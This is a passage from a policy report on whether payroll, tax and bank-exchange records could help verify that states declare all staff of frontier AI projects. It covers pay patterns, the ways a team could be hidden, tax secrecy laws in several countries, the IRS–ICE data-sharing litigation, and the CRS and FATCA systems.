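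Salaries elsewhere are lower but still high by local standards. Huxiu's *大厂疯抢AI人* (2026), a Chinese magazine article, gives average pay in early 2026 as 132,796 yuan a month (about $220,000 a year) for AI scientists and team leaders, and 74,441 yuan a month (about $125,000 a year) for algorithm researchers. Annual packages for the most sought-after specialists in China reach 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million), according to ChinaTechNews. In Israel, Globes' *AI researchers command lavish salaries* (2026) puts the top of the range at 90,000 shekels a month before stock options.

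A single threshold for all countries would therefore fail. A limit of $500,000 would catch many engineers in San Francisco but hardly any in Hangzhou, and a limit low enough for Hangzhou would catch a large part of San Francisco's workforce. Even separate thresholds for each country would miss a government laboratory that pays civil service salaries. For the most senior people, checking names would probably work better than checking pay, because there may be few enough of them for a verifier to follow individually. A recruiter quoted in Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* thinks only about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model.

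#### When shares become wages

Share awards make recorded pay much harder to interpret. In the United States, shares usually count as wages when they vest, meaning the employee gains full ownership. An ordinary stock option counts when the employee uses it to buy shares. The wage record shows what the shares are worth on that date, which may be years after the company promised them.

Suppose an engineer earns a salary of $300,000 and receives 4,000 shares worth $100 each, of which 1,000 vest every year. If the share price is $150 at the end of the first year and $400 at the end of the second, the engineer's recorded pay goes from $450,000 to $700,000, even though the engineer has the same job and has had no rise.

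In a private company, shares sometimes vest only when the company lists on a stock exchange. Several years of awards can then appear as income in a single quarter, for office managers as well as researchers. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that OpenAI has shortened the vesting schedule for new employees, so their share income will appear sooner after they join than it did for earlier hires. One-off cash bonuses also concentrate income in a short period. Calcalist cites a report that OpenAI gave some research and engineering staff several million dollars each in a single month in 2025.

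Stock options can make people appear to be on a former employer's payroll. A researcher who left a company in 2024 and exercises old stock options in 2026 will normally receive a Form W-2 from that company for 2026. The verifier might conclude that the researcher had returned or had never left.

There are partial remedies. Form W-2 has a code that separates out income from ordinary options, though it has none for vested shares. A verifier could also ignore any quarter in which pay suddenly jumps and look for people whose pay stays high for a year. This would remove many lump sums, but it would also miss anyone who joined a hidden team in the past few months. The wage data would still leave out unexercised options and capital gains.

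### How often a flag would be right

A hypothetical country has a million workers, 200 of whom belong to an undeclared AI team. The verifier flags anyone whose pay resembles an AI researcher's. This rule catches 80 per cent of the hidden staff and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else.

The rule catches 160 of the 200 hidden staff, but it also flags 1 per cent of the other 999,800 workers, or 9,998 people. The verifier therefore has a list of 10,158 names, of which about 1.6 per cent are hidden staff. Nearly all the others are workers such as surgeons, bankers and executives. The rule does badly because hidden staff are so rare. Catching all 200 would raise the figure only to about 2 per cent.

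Now suppose that the verifier starts from 5,000 known researchers, including 120 of the hidden staff. A rule based on where these people now work and what they are paid again catches 80 per cent of those 120, but it wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else, a higher rate than before.

| | Pay rule for all workers | Rule for known researchers |
|---|---|---|
| **People searched** | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |
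| **Hidden staff among them** | 200 | 120 |
| **Hidden staff flagged** | 160 | 96 |
| **Others flagged** | 9,998 | About 98 |
| **Share of flags that are right** | 1.6 per cent | About 50 per cent |

About half of these flags are right, even though the rule wrongly flags innocent people at twice the rate. A team of investigators could check 194 people in a few weeks, but checking 10,158 might take years. However, this search could not have found 80 of the hidden staff, because they were never on the list of known researchers. It also missed 24 others, so more than half the team remains unflagged. That may not matter much if the 96 people correctly flagged all lead to the same employer.

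The pay rule becomes much more useful if the verifier counts flags by employer. An ordinary company with 200 staff would have about two flags, while a company that employed the whole hidden team would have 160. A hedge fund might also have many flags, but the verifier would have a short list of companies to visit instead of 10,158 people to check. The state could respond by spreading the team over 50 companies of four people each, but the work would be harder to manage and the state would need 50 cover stories.

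In a country that is honouring the agreement, the rule for known researchers would still flag 2 per cent of the 5,000, or 100 innocent people. An agreement would therefore have to treat a flag as a reason to ask a question, not as an accusation.

### Disguises and the traces they leave

So far the hidden team has appeared in the wage file under its members' real names and with their real pay. A state or company that wanted to hide the team would probably try to change the names, the pay or both.

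The simplest way for a laboratory to hide staff is to hire them through a staffing agency, though such hiring is often not meant to hide anything. The engineers appear in the wage file under the agency's name, and the laboratory's own payroll looks small. An agency with 80 very well-paid engineers and only one client would look odd, but the verifier would need business records as well as wage records to find the client. In countries with a value added tax, the agency's invoices could show who the client is.

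A shell employer is a company that exists mainly to hide who is in charge. American states already look for a similar arrangement in employers' quarterly wage reports. Employers that lay off many workers pay a higher rate of unemployment insurance, and some avoided it by moving their staff to a new company with a lower rate. In 2004 Congress required states to penalise this practice. States can use software to search the reports for groups of workers who move together from one employer account to another. A verifier could search for groups of AI researchers in the same way.

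The organisers of a hidden team could avoid this by recruiting people one at a time from different places. The shell would still have a payroll and no customers, but so do many genuine AI start-ups. Before it had released a product, Thinking Machines Lab was paying four technical staff $450,000 to $500,000 each, according to PYMNTS. A verifier would have to find out where the money came from, which wage records don't show.

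A secret state programme is harder to find. The state may leave the programme's staff out of the files or list them under a false employer. In 1999 Valerie Plame, an undercover CIA officer, had W-2 forms that named her employer as Brewster-Jennings & Associates. The columnist Robert Novak found the firm's name in a public record of a political donation by Plame, and in 2003 American officials confirmed that it was a CIA front. Someone who checked only that Plame had a wage record would have found nothing wrong.

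The clearest trace of such a programme may be a group of people who disappear. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He correctly suspected a secret bomb project and wrote to Stalin about it. Wage records could show a similar gap if 30 language model researchers left their employers within a few months and none of them appeared elsewhere in the records.

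A careful government would keep those 30 on their old payrolls, so their wage records would look normal. Their colleagues would notice that they never came to work, but the verifier would learn this only through interviews. If the government changed old records instead, the verifier might detect this by comparing them with copies it had kept from earlier years, if the agreement allowed it to keep them.

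When a worker uses someone else's identity, the records are complete but name the wrong person. North Korea has used this method to get its IT workers hired for remote jobs at American companies, which believed they were hiring Americans. In July 2025 a federal court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers. The companies sent work laptops to her house, and the workers used them from abroad. According to the US Justice Department, the scheme involved 68 stolen identities and 309 American businesses, and brought in more than $17 million. Much of this income entered the tax and Social Security records under the names of the people whose identities were stolen.

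A company that declares staff using other people's identities often leaves traces in tax and social security records. A person whose identity was used may receive a tax demand for wages from a company they don't know, or may appear to have full-time jobs in two distant states. Several employees of different companies may share a home address. These signs are easy to search for, but none is conclusive, since some people do have two jobs and relatives often live together.

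Issuing genuine documents in an invented name would serve a government better than stealing an identity, because no real person would receive a strange tax demand. But the invented person would have no earlier jobs or pension contributions, which would be unusual for a 35-year-old on a senior researcher's salary. Unless the government invented those records too, such a person might be easier to find than someone using a stolen identity.

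Foreign pay can be missing from the wage file even when no one uses a false name or company. In December 2021 a jury in Boston convicted Charles Lieber, then a chemistry professor at Harvard, of lying to federal authorities about his ties to Wuhan University of Technology and to the Thousand Talents Plan, a Chinese recruitment programme. His contract with the Wuhan university provided for up to $50,000 a month. The jury also convicted him of filing false tax returns for 2013 and 2014 and of failing to report a Chinese bank account.

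Harvard's wage reports could not have revealed any of this, because they covered only what Harvard paid. The university in Wuhan was not an American employer and had no reason to report wages to the IRS, and Lieber received some of the money in cash. Prosecutors used his tax returns to show what he had left out, but they could do so only because they already had other evidence of the payments, including emails and his own statements to the FBI. A verifier would also find a tax return most useful when there was a contract or bank record to compare it with.

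A general search for researchers with foreign income would mostly find lawful cases. Akcigit and colleagues found that about 55 per cent of AI researchers in American industry between 2011 and 2021 were born abroad, and many of them may own a flat or have savings in their home country. The verifier would need that country's wage records to learn whether one of them had a second employer there.

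## Tax secrecy laws and their exceptions

These checks require legal access to the records. A tax secrecy law usually starts with a general ban on disclosure and then lists exceptions, called gateways, each limited to a particular recipient and purpose and often subject to a set procedure. Officials who disclose anything outside the gateways can lose their jobs or go to prison, so they have good reason to refuse a request if no gateway clearly applies, however sensible the request may be.

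### Section 6103

Section 6103 of the U.S. tax code, *Confidentiality and disclosure of returns and return information*, protects a taxpayer's identity and the nature, source and amount of their income, all of which appear on a Form W-2. Disclosure means making the information known "to any person in any manner whatever", so it includes answering a hit/no-hit query, which returns only whether a person or a pair of facts is in a file. If a verifier asked the IRS whether a named engineer had a W-2 from Anthropic last year, an official who answered "yes" would be disclosing the source of the engineer's income.

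Congress wrote the present US tax secrecy rules in 1976, after Watergate. Before that, a president could open tax returns to other agencies by executive order. In January 1973, Richard Nixon gave the Department of Agriculture access to farmers' returns, officially for statistics. A president could have opened the returns of every AI researcher in the country the same way. The 1976 rules replaced this power with a list of exceptions to secrecy, and Congress has kept adding to the list.

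Wilful disclosure of tax records is a felony with a maximum sentence of five years. Charles Littlejohn, an IRS contractor who leaked those of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy Americans, received the maximum in January 2024. Looking at a record without authority is also a crime. Taxpayers can sue for at least $1,000 per disclosure, unless it resulted from an honest misreading of the law.

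Some access is possible without any new law, because taxpayers may name anyone to receive their records. American mortgage lenders routinely have borrowers sign a form that lets the IRS send the lender a transcript of their income. A laboratory's declared staff could sign a similar form for a verifier, who would then have official confirmation of where each of them works. This would test whether the declared list is correct, but it would not reveal the people the verifier most wants to find, because they are not on the list and nobody will ask them to sign.

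A neighbouring section of the U.S. Code also allows the IRS to carry out a special statistical study for anyone who asks in writing. The results must not identify any taxpayer, including a company, even indirectly. The IRS could perhaps tell a verifier how many people in California earned more than $1 million in wages, but not how many of them worked for OpenAI.

### Crime and terrorism

In criminal investigations, the procedure for getting tax information depends on who supplied it. If the taxpayer filed it, investigators need a court order. The judge must have reasonable cause to believe that someone has committed a specific crime and that the information may be relevant, and must find that investigators cannot reasonably get it elsewhere. If the information came from someone else, a written request from the head of an agency is enough. The employer files the W-2, so a written request is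 probably enough to get an employee's wage record.

The written request must give the taxpayer's name and address, the tax period, the legal authority for the investigation and the reason the information may be relevant. Only officials "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation may receive the information, and they may use it for nothing else.

A verifier could use this exception only if Congress made it a crime to leave someone off a declaration. Even then, investigators would need a suspect. They could ask about a researcher they believed to be working on an undeclared project, or they could name the company as the taxpayer and ask for all its W-2s. The second request would probably require a court order, because the company filed those forms itself.

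The terrorism exception is wider, since intelligence agencies can use it and the IRS can pass on information without a request. But it relies on the definitions of terrorism in criminal law, and training a model does not meet them, even if a secret superintelligence project would arguably endanger more people than most terrorist attacks.

### The Social Security copy

Section 6103 covers the information on W-2s even though the Social Security Administration receives the forms before the IRS does. The Social Security Administration's *Disclosure of Tax Return Information* (2023), part of its staff manual, classes the names, employers, wages and periods on W-2s as tax return information. According to a legal memorandum published by Tax Notes, this is because the agency processes the forms on the IRS's behalf. A federal appeals court upheld this view in 2012. A copy that a worker hands over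 in person is not tax return information, so a verifier could ask people for their own W-2s, but would then have to trust the copies.

The tax code does not protect "quarters of coverage", the units in which American workers earn pension rights, even though they are derived from the forms. The IRS has told the agency that they are not return information because nobody can work out a person's wages from them. In 2026 a worker who earns $7,560 or more during the year gets all four quarters. These records could show that a researcher who had dropped out of public view still had paid work in the United States, but not who the employer was. Other rules still restrict who may see them.

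Congress has allowed bulk matching of W-2 records for some purposes. The Social Security Administration's *Disclosure of Tax Return Information Without Consent* (2024) gives examples of agencies that may receive wage data, mostly to run benefit programmes or collect child support. None of the examples is a foreign government or international body. The Social Security Administration must also send the Department of Homeland Security the names and addresses of certain foreigners who have earnings but whose Social Security numbers were not issued for work, along with who paid them and how much.

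The existing data match most similar to a verifier's task is done for Medicare. The Social Security Administration identifies people on Medicare who have wages from an employer that issued at least 20 W-2s. It then gives Medicare's administrators the employer's name, address and tax number, and the number of W-2s it issued. They use this to work out whether the employer's health plan should pay a bill before Medicare does. If the starting list were 5,000 known AI researchers, the same procedure would show where they all work. This kind of matching is already routine, but the law allows this procedure only for Medicare.

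California's quarterly wage reports go to the state, so section 6103 does not cover them. Federal regulations require states to keep these reports confidential but let them disclose wage data to American public officials who need it for their duties, if state law allows it. An American official whom Congress put in charge of an AI agreement might therefore find the state's file easier to use than the IRS's. A foreign inspector would not count as a public official under these regulations.

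### Could an AI agreement count as a tax convention?

The exception for foreign governments, section 6103(k)(4), allows the IRS to disclose returns to the competent authority of a government that has an income tax or gift and estate tax convention with the United States, or another "convention or bilateral agreement relating to the exchange of tax information". The disclosure must stay within the terms of that convention or agreement.

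If states sent each other payroll data under one clause of an AI agreement, the agreement would, on a literal reading, relate to the exchange of tax information, whatever its other clauses covered. Section 6105, on information exchanged under tax treaties, gives this reading some support because its definition of a tax convention includes multilateral agreements on exchanging "tax relevant information", though the definition applies only to that section. The heading of paragraph (k)(4) refers to tax conventions, but headings in the tax code have no legal effect.

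A court could also read the phrase more narrowly. It ends a list of tax treaties, and judges often read a general phrase in that position as covering only things similar to those listed. An arms control treaty with one clause on payroll is not much like an income tax convention. A multilateral agreement that the president signed without the Senate's approval also might not count as a "convention" or a "bilateral agreement".

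An international verifier almost certainly could not receive the records under section 6103(k)(4), because it is not the competent authority of a foreign government. The agreement could instead have the records sent to each state's tax office. That might satisfy (k)(4), but the tax office would then need permission to pass them to the people checking declarations, and tax treaties restrict this. American officials would face similar limits on records from abroad. Under section 6105, they may pass these on only as the tax treaty allows, except for terrorism-related disclosures to which the foreign government consents in writing.

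A ratified treaty could in principle override section 6103, because the later of a treaty and a statute prevails when they conflict. But courts try to avoid finding such conflicts, and IRS employees, who can face prison for unlawful disclosure, will not want to share records before a court has ruled that the treaty prevails. A new statute permitting the disclosure would be much safer.

### The IRS–ICE dispute

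In 2025 the Trump administration tried to use the exception for written requests in criminal investigations to match a list of people against IRS files. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which carries out deportations, wanted their addresses. The effort began on 18 February 2025, when ICE asked the IRS to help find about 700,000 people with final orders of removal, according to *Memorandum & Order* (Talwani, 2026), a ruling by a federal judge in Massachusetts. At the time, the IRS manual told staff to refuse requests for addresses alone, because the law requires the requesting agency to supply an address.

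The IRS and ICE signed an agreement on 7 April. ICE would send names and addresses and state the crime under investigation, such as wilfully staying in the country for more than 90 days after a final removal order. The deal led the acting head of the IRS to resign, according to *The IRS turned over confidential taxpayer info to ICE ‘approximately 42,695 times.’* (Hussein, 2026). Ten days after the signing, the IRS removed the refusal from its manual.

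ICE then sent a file listing about 1.28 million people. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) describes how the IRS processed it. For most of the matches, the IRS compared the name and taxpayer number in ICE's file with its own records and released the last known address if both agreed. It did not compare the addresses. It only required ICE's address field to contain a five- or nine-digit number that could pass for a postcode, so it accepted entries such as "Unknown Address".

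The IRS released 47,289 addresses, about 3.7 per cent of the number requested. It had matched 42,695 of them by taxpayer number. A single ICE employee received the results. Spending one hour on each person would have taken that employee about 24 years, so it is hard to see how they could have been "personally and directly engaged" in every investigation.

In February 2026 the IRS admitted that some of the requests had been deficient, and estimated that ICE had supplied incomplete addresses for fewer than 5 per cent of the 47,289 people (at most about 2,360). But Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly found that the IRS had broken the law "approximately 42,695 times", because it had not checked the address for anyone it matched by number. In a bulk match, omitting one check can make every result unlawful, even where the data was correct. At the minimum of $1,000 each, damages would be about $43 million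 if all these people sued and the IRS could not show that it had acted in good faith.

There are three lawsuits. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., has ruled once for the government and once against it, but the rulings don't conflict because they concern different questions.

*Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* concerned the agreement as written. On 24 February 2026 the court refused to block it, finding that the law probably allows the IRS to give out an address without a court order if it receives a proper request. Bloomberg Government's *IRS Info Sharing for ICE Enforcement Withstands Court Appeal* (2026) reported that government lawyers had conceded that sharing on this scale was unprecedented. But the judges declined to add a ban on mass requests to what Congress had written.

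In *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. IRS*, which concerned what the IRS had actually done, Judge Kollar-Kotelly ordered the agency in November 2025 to stop sharing information with Homeland Security through this gateway unless it strictly complied with section 6103. The appeals court upheld her order on 8 September 2026, finding that the procedure was probably unlawful because it did not require ICE to supply an address or limit the recipients to the people conducting each investigation. According to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*, the judges added that the IRS was "on notice twice over" and that wilful disclosure had steep civil and criminal consequences. That warning would make it harder for officials to claim they had made an honest mistake.

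The Massachusetts case concerns the addresses ICE already has. On 5 February 2026 Talwani barred ICE and Homeland Security from viewing, using or copying them. The appeals court in Boston heard the government's challenge on 7 October. Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing* reported that the judges repeatedly suggested the government's argument could let it target almost anyone's returns. The court had not then ruled, and both injunctions were still in force. All these rulings are preliminary, and no court has given a final judgment on the agreement.

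*Centro* does not rule out bulk matching, since a court may accept a million requests if each one is complete. A personnel declaration that included home addresses would meet one of the requirements that ICE missed. But every request would still need a criminal investigation and an investigator working on it, and most of the people a verifier wants to look up are not suspected of a crime.

### Britain, Germany and China

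Section 18 of Britain's Commissioners for Revenue and Customs Act 2005 forbids HMRC officials to disclose information that HMRC holds in connection with its functions. Wrongly disclosing information about an identifiable person can lead to two years in prison. HMRC may disclose information to carry out its own functions, but the courts read this exception narrowly. In 2012 a senior HMRC official, Dave Hartnett, told two journalists off the record what he thought of a film financier's tax schemes. HMRC argued that good relations with the press helped it to collect tax, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that Hartnett had broken the duty of confidentiality.

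Parliament has created many exceptions, called gateways, in other acts. HMRC may give information to the intelligence services, to criminal investigators in Britain or abroad, and to the Home Office for immigration control. The Home Office can therefore lawfully check whether an employer pays a sponsored foreign worker the promised salary. American immigration officials have no gateway this broad.

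Section 20 of the 2005 Act allows some disclosures in the public interest. HMRC may, for example, disclose information to help a foreign public body fight crime if an international agreement on the movement of persons, goods or services requires it. An AI agreement would probably not qualify. However, the Treasury can add new kinds of disclosure by regulation, with Parliament's approval, if they relate to national security, public safety, public health or crime. A government that considered unchecked AI development a threat to national security might use this power to let a verifier see wage records without a new act. This option makes Britain the easiest of these countries to bring into such an arrangement.

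Germany protects tax data and social insurance data under separate laws. A tax office may disclose a record if the taxpayer consents, if a federal law expressly permits it, or if there is a compelling public interest, such as preventing grave harm to the common good. A minister might argue that the public-interest exception covers a hidden superintelligence project, but it would hardly justify disclosing every laboratory's payroll each year. An official who breaks tax secrecy can receive up to two years in prison.

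The German notifications with the nine-digit activity key are social data. Section 72 of Book X of the Social Code allows the intelligence services and the federal criminal police to obtain a person's name, date and place of birth, addresses, and current and former employers. These are almost exactly the details a verifier would want about a researcher who had left a declared laboratory. But only German security agencies can use the provision, and only in individual cases. An agreement that relied on both tax and social insurance files would need an exception permitting disclosure in both tax secrecy law and social data law.

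China's tax collection law requires tax offices to keep taxpayers' information confidential, and officials who fail to do so face disciplinary action. Rules issued in 2008 let courts, prosecutors and the police consult the files for their cases. Taxpayers can see their own records and download an official statement of tax paid, with a code that lets others check that it is genuine.

China's law on state secrets would probably matter more to a verifier than its tax secrecy rules. It covers science and technology as well as defence, and the authorities decide what to classify. The payroll of a military AI laboratory would presumably be secret, and the government might classify a civilian laboratory's too. Illegally giving state secrets to a foreign organisation normally carries five to ten years in prison, and in the worst cases the death penalty. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, companies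 and individuals also need official approval before giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency. A verifier's access would therefore depend mainly on a political decision, which the government could reverse by classifying the records later.

General data protection laws, such as the European Union's GDPR, apply on top of these secrecy rules and can restrict transfers abroad.

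### Norway's open tax lists

Norway publishes some tax information that other countries keep secret. Every year its tax administration releases a list of taxpayers with their net income, net wealth and tax. Anyone with a Norwegian electronic identity can log in and look up a neighbour or colleague. For some years newspapers ran searchable copies, and people could look each other up anonymously. Since 2014 people have been able to see who looked them up, and searches fell to about a tenth of their earlier number.

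Norway publishes a list of taxpayers' incomes, and people there still file tax returns, so a state can evidently give up some secrecy without losing its tax system. In the 1920s, American newspapers also printed how much tax prominent people had paid, but Congress soon ended the practice. Norway's list would be of limited use to a verifier. It might show that a researcher's income had tripled, but it does not name the employer, and the monthly pay reports that Norwegian employers file remain confidential.

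### Who could receive a wage record today

The table applies these rules to one employee's wage record as the law stands in late 2026.

| Would-be recipient | US Form W-2 | UK payroll submission | German social insurance notification | Chinese withholding return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The employee** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Someone the employee chooses** | Yes, with signed consent | Yes, but the employer may also have to consent | Generally yes, with consent | The employee can pass on an official tax statement |
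| **Domestic criminal investigators** | Yes, for a specific investigation, sometimes with a court order | Yes | Yes, usually with a judge's order | Yes |
| **Domestic intelligence agencies** | For terrorism only | Yes | Identity, addresses and employers, in individual cases | Yes |
| **Domestic officials checking an AI declaration** | No, though a state wage file might be open to them | No, unless the Treasury makes regulations | No | No express gateway |
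| **A foreign tax authority** | Yes, under a tax treaty | Yes, under a tax treaty | Not from this file, but from the tax file under a tax treaty | Yes, under a tax treaty |
| **Foreign officials checking an AI declaration** | Only with the employee's consent | Only with consent, or for a criminal investigation | Only with consent | No express gateway |
| **An international verifier** | Only with the employee's consent | Only with consent, unless the Treasury makes regulations | Only with consent | No express gateway |

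## Automatic exchange of bank data: the Common Reporting Standard and FATCA

Since the mid-2010s, tax authorities have sent each other bank account reports in bulk under two systems. FATCA, the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act, is an American law of 2010 that makes foreign banks report accounts held by US persons. The Common Reporting Standard (CRS) is a similar scheme from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. OECD (2025) counted 116 jurisdictions that had begun automatic exchange. In 2024 they exchanged information on 171 million accounts holding almost €13 trillion. No closer model exists for sending personal financial records across borders on this scale, though neither system was built to track employment.

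### One account, two reports

Suppose a machine learning researcher who lives in Paris opens a savings account at a London bank in March 2026. The bank has to find out where the researcher is resident for tax, so it asks for a self-certification, a statement of the customer's name, home address, date of birth, every country of tax residence and a tax number for each.

The bank must then compare this statement with the documents it collects for its money-laundering checks. If the researcher claims to live in London but the documents show an address in Paris, the bank needs a new statement or a reasonable explanation. The commentary in the OECD's *International Standards for Automatic Exchange of Information in Tax Matters* gives the example of a diplomat, who can live in one country and be resident for tax in another. The bank must normally obtain the statement on the day the account opens,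 and otherwise within 90 days.

The bank must report the account to HMRC by 31 May 2027. HMRC then has until the end of September to send the data to France, because the OECD expects tax authorities to exchange each year's data within nine months of the year's end. The French tax office may first learn of the account 18 months after it opened. For an account opened in early January, the delay could be almost 21 months, much longer than for any of the wage filings in the United States.

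HMRC's *IEIM400580*, a page of its guidance for banks, lists what the report contains. The bank reports the researcher's name, address, country of tax residence, tax number, and date and place of birth, though it may omit some of these in certain cases. It also reports its own name, the account number and the year-end balance. For a savings account it adds the year's interest, and for a custodial account, which holds shares and other investments, it adds interest, dividends, other income and the total proceeds from sales. Starting with 2026, banks must also report the type of account, whether it is new, and how many people share it. None of these fields records the researcher's employer, job or dates of employment.

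If the researcher was born in Boston and is therefore an American citizen, the bank must make a second report under FATCA, because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live. The bank again reports to HMRC, which passes the data to the IRS. HMRC's *IEIM402005* shows that the two reports share most of their fields, although only the CRS requires a place of birth. Two foreign governments would then have data on the same savings account, but the data would not identify the researcher's employer.

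Tax offices use these data much as a verifier would use wage records. In Switzerland, the cantonal tax authorities check whether taxpayers have declared their foreign accounts, as the Swiss Federal Tax Administration's *AEOI exchange of information with 101 countries* explains. Comparing the taxpayer's list with the foreign bank's works because the bank usually gains nothing by hiding the account.

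### Traces of a foreign salary

Suppose an undeclared laboratory abroad pays the Paris researcher £20,000 a month into the London account. The bank's report would not list the twelve payments. If the researcher saved all the money, the balance at the end of the year would be £240,000 higher, which would look odd next to a French tax return showing a modest university salary. But an inheritance or the sale of a flat could produce the same increase.

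The researcher could also empty the account on 30 December, so that the bank reported a balance close to zero, but the interest would still show that the account had held a lot of money earlier in the year. With a payment at the start of each month, the average balance over the year would be about £130,000, and at 3 per cent the bank would pay about £3,900 in interest. A more careful researcher would move the money every month or choose an account that pays no interest.

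Custodial accounts could reveal more, because AI companies pay so much in shares. If a researcher sold £2 million of shares through a foreign broker, the broker's report would include that sum. But it would not name the company that issued the shares, so a tax office could not tell an OpenAI employee from someone who had inherited a portfolio.

Some people might have their pay sent to a company they own. If the company is passive (it mostly earns investment income), the bank must identify the people who control it and report any who live in another participating country. A shell employer with 40 engineers would probably count as an active business, so the bank would not have to report its owners. The CRS also exempts accounts held by governments, so banks would not report a state laboratory's own accounts.

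The largest gap is that both systems depend on where the account is and who holds it, regardless of where the money comes from. If the hidden laboratory paid into the researcher's ordinary account in Paris, the French bank would have no foreign resident to report. The bank would see every transfer, but automatic exchange would not pass that information on. Bank data could help a verifier who already suspects a particular person, but they would be a poor way to search for unknown members of a team.

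### The legal layers of the CRS

The CRS rests on two international agreements, which the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, has described. The first is the Multilateral Convention, a treaty that allows tax authorities to exchange information and limits what they may do with it. Under this treaty, competent authorities sign a second agreement that sets out which data they will send, how and when. They can therefore add a new kind of exchange without negotiating a new treaty between each pair of countries.

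A government that signs both agreements can still decline to exchange data with a signatory it does not trust, because each exchange relationship has to be activated separately. The OECD's *Automatic Exchange of Information* page lists the relationships currently in place.

Each state also needs a domestic law that makes banks ask customers where they live, since a treaty between governments does not do this by itself. Finally, independent experts assess whether the tax authority can keep the data confidential. They examine its written policies and how well these work in practice, according to HMRC's *IEIM406020*. A state that passes may use the data for tax, and for other purposes only if the sending state's law allows it and that state's competent authority agrees.

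The OECD adopted the Common Reporting Standard in February 2014. The first group of countries planned to begin exchanging data in September 2017, and a second group, including China, a year later, according to the OECD's *Signatories of the Multilateral Competent Authority Agreement* (2025). Even the fastest countries therefore needed more than three and a half years to set up the exchange, although FATCA had already made many of their banks collect similar data.

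Changing the standard has been no quicker. The OECD adopted a set of amendments in August 2022, but British banks didn't begin collecting the extra data until 2026, and other countries will first receive it in 2027. If governments agreed today to add the employer's name to these reports, they would first exchange it in late 2031 on a similar timetable. Banks often ask new customers where they work, but have less reason to notice when a customer changes jobs.

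### A penalty instead of a treaty

The United States imposed FATCA without waiting for other countries to agree. A foreign bank that doesn't comply generally faces a 30 per cent American tax on payments from its US securities, such as bond interest, according to Mondaq's *EU Court of Justice to Examine GDPR Compliance of FATCA-Related Bank Data Transfers*. Few large banks could give up American investments, so most had a strong reason to comply.

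Many foreign banks could not give customers' data to the IRS because their own countries' laws prohibited it. Intergovernmental agreements remove these legal obstacles, according to the IRS's *FATCA information for governments*. Under a Model 1 agreement, banks report to their own tax authority, which sends the data to the IRS. Under Model 2, they report to the IRS directly. The U.S. Treasury's *Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act* page lists 113 jurisdictions with an agreement or an understanding.

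The United States sends less account information than it receives. Some Model 1 agreements require it to send nothing back. Under the reciprocal ones, it sends details of interest and some other American income, but not account balances or the proceeds of sales. In those reciprocal agreements, the United States acknowledges that it needs to reach an equivalent level of exchange, as the OECD's *AEOI Commitments* notes. The Obama and Biden administrations both asked Congress to require fuller reports from American banks, without success.

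Switzerland signed an agreement in 2024 that would replace its Model 2 agreement and make this limited exchange reciprocal, but FinTech Global's *Comply Exchange's August report tracks global tax shake-up* (2026) reported that the new agreement will not take effect before 2029.

### The United States and China

The United States and China, the two leading AI states, have no common system for exchanging bank data. The United States relies on FATCA and has never joined the CRS. China signed the CRS competent authority agreement in December 2015, and its first exchange was due in September 2018.

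In 2014 the two governments also reached a FATCA agreement "in substance", meaning they had settled its content but not signed it. China Briefing's *China Agrees to FATCA Compliance* reported at the time that the Chinese authorities would get information on Chinese taxpayers in return. The Treasury still lists the agreement as one of seven with this status, but treats it as in effect from 30 June 2014, which spares Chinese banks the 30 per cent tax. China has thus had the main benefit of an agreement for more than twelve years without a signed treaty that obliges it to send any information.

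FATCA was meant to expose accounts like the Chinese one that Harvard chemist Charles Lieber failed to report. A working agreement with China might have alerted the IRS to such an account, but the report would have shown only the balance and interest, not a contract with a university in Wuhan.

Hong Kong has its own Model 2 agreement, in force since 2016, so its banks report American customers directly to the IRS. An American researcher working in Shenzhen might therefore come to the IRS's attention through a bank account in Hong Kong, but not through one in Shenzhen.

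The next table shows which foreign tax authority would automatically receive data on a researcher's personal account, assuming the researcher is not an American citizen living abroad.

| Researcher lives in | Account is in | Foreign tax authority that receives data |
|---|---|---|
| **Paris** | London | French, under the CRS |
| **Beijing** | London | Chinese, under the CRS |
| **San Francisco** | London | American, under FATCA |
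| **Paris** | San Francisco | French, under FATCA, but without the balance |
| **Beijing** | San Francisco | Probably none |
| **San Francisco** | Beijing | None that a signed agreement guarantees |
| **Paris** | Paris | None |

An AI agreement would probably matter most between the United States and China, but each government can learn more about its residents' bank accounts in the United Kingdom than about those they hold in the other country.

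### Bulgaria and Russia

In July 2019 a hacker broke into the systems of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency, and the media received a large amount of its data. Some of it had come from other countries under the CRS. Tax Notes reported that this was the first breach of CRS data. *Switzerland stops information exchange with Bulgaria* (Angeloni, 2019) reports that the leak exposed the details of about four million people.

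After a data breach at Bulgaria's tax agency, the Global Forum, the OECD-based body that oversees the exchange, suspended other countries' obligation to send data to Bulgaria and sent a team of security experts. Its *Statement on the data breach in the National Revenue Agency of Bulgaria* (2019) said that the shared system for transmitting data between tax authorities was not involved. The breach occurred at the agency that stored the data after they arrived. Every country has to meet the security standards before its partners send it data, so Bulgaria had presumably passed its assessment.

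For a time, Bulgaria had to keep sending multinational groups' country-by-country tax reports abroad without receiving any in return. Its revenue agency told companies about this in December 2019, as Diacron Group's *Interim measures for non-reciprocal status for automatic exchange of CbC reports* (2020) describes. A later OECD review found that Bulgaria's partners had no concerns about how it received their CRS data.

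A leaked file on frontier AI staff could do more harm than a leaked bank balance, because a foreign intelligence service could use it to recruit or threaten the people listed. If a hundred countries each held a copy, a breach at the least secure tax office would be enough to expose it.

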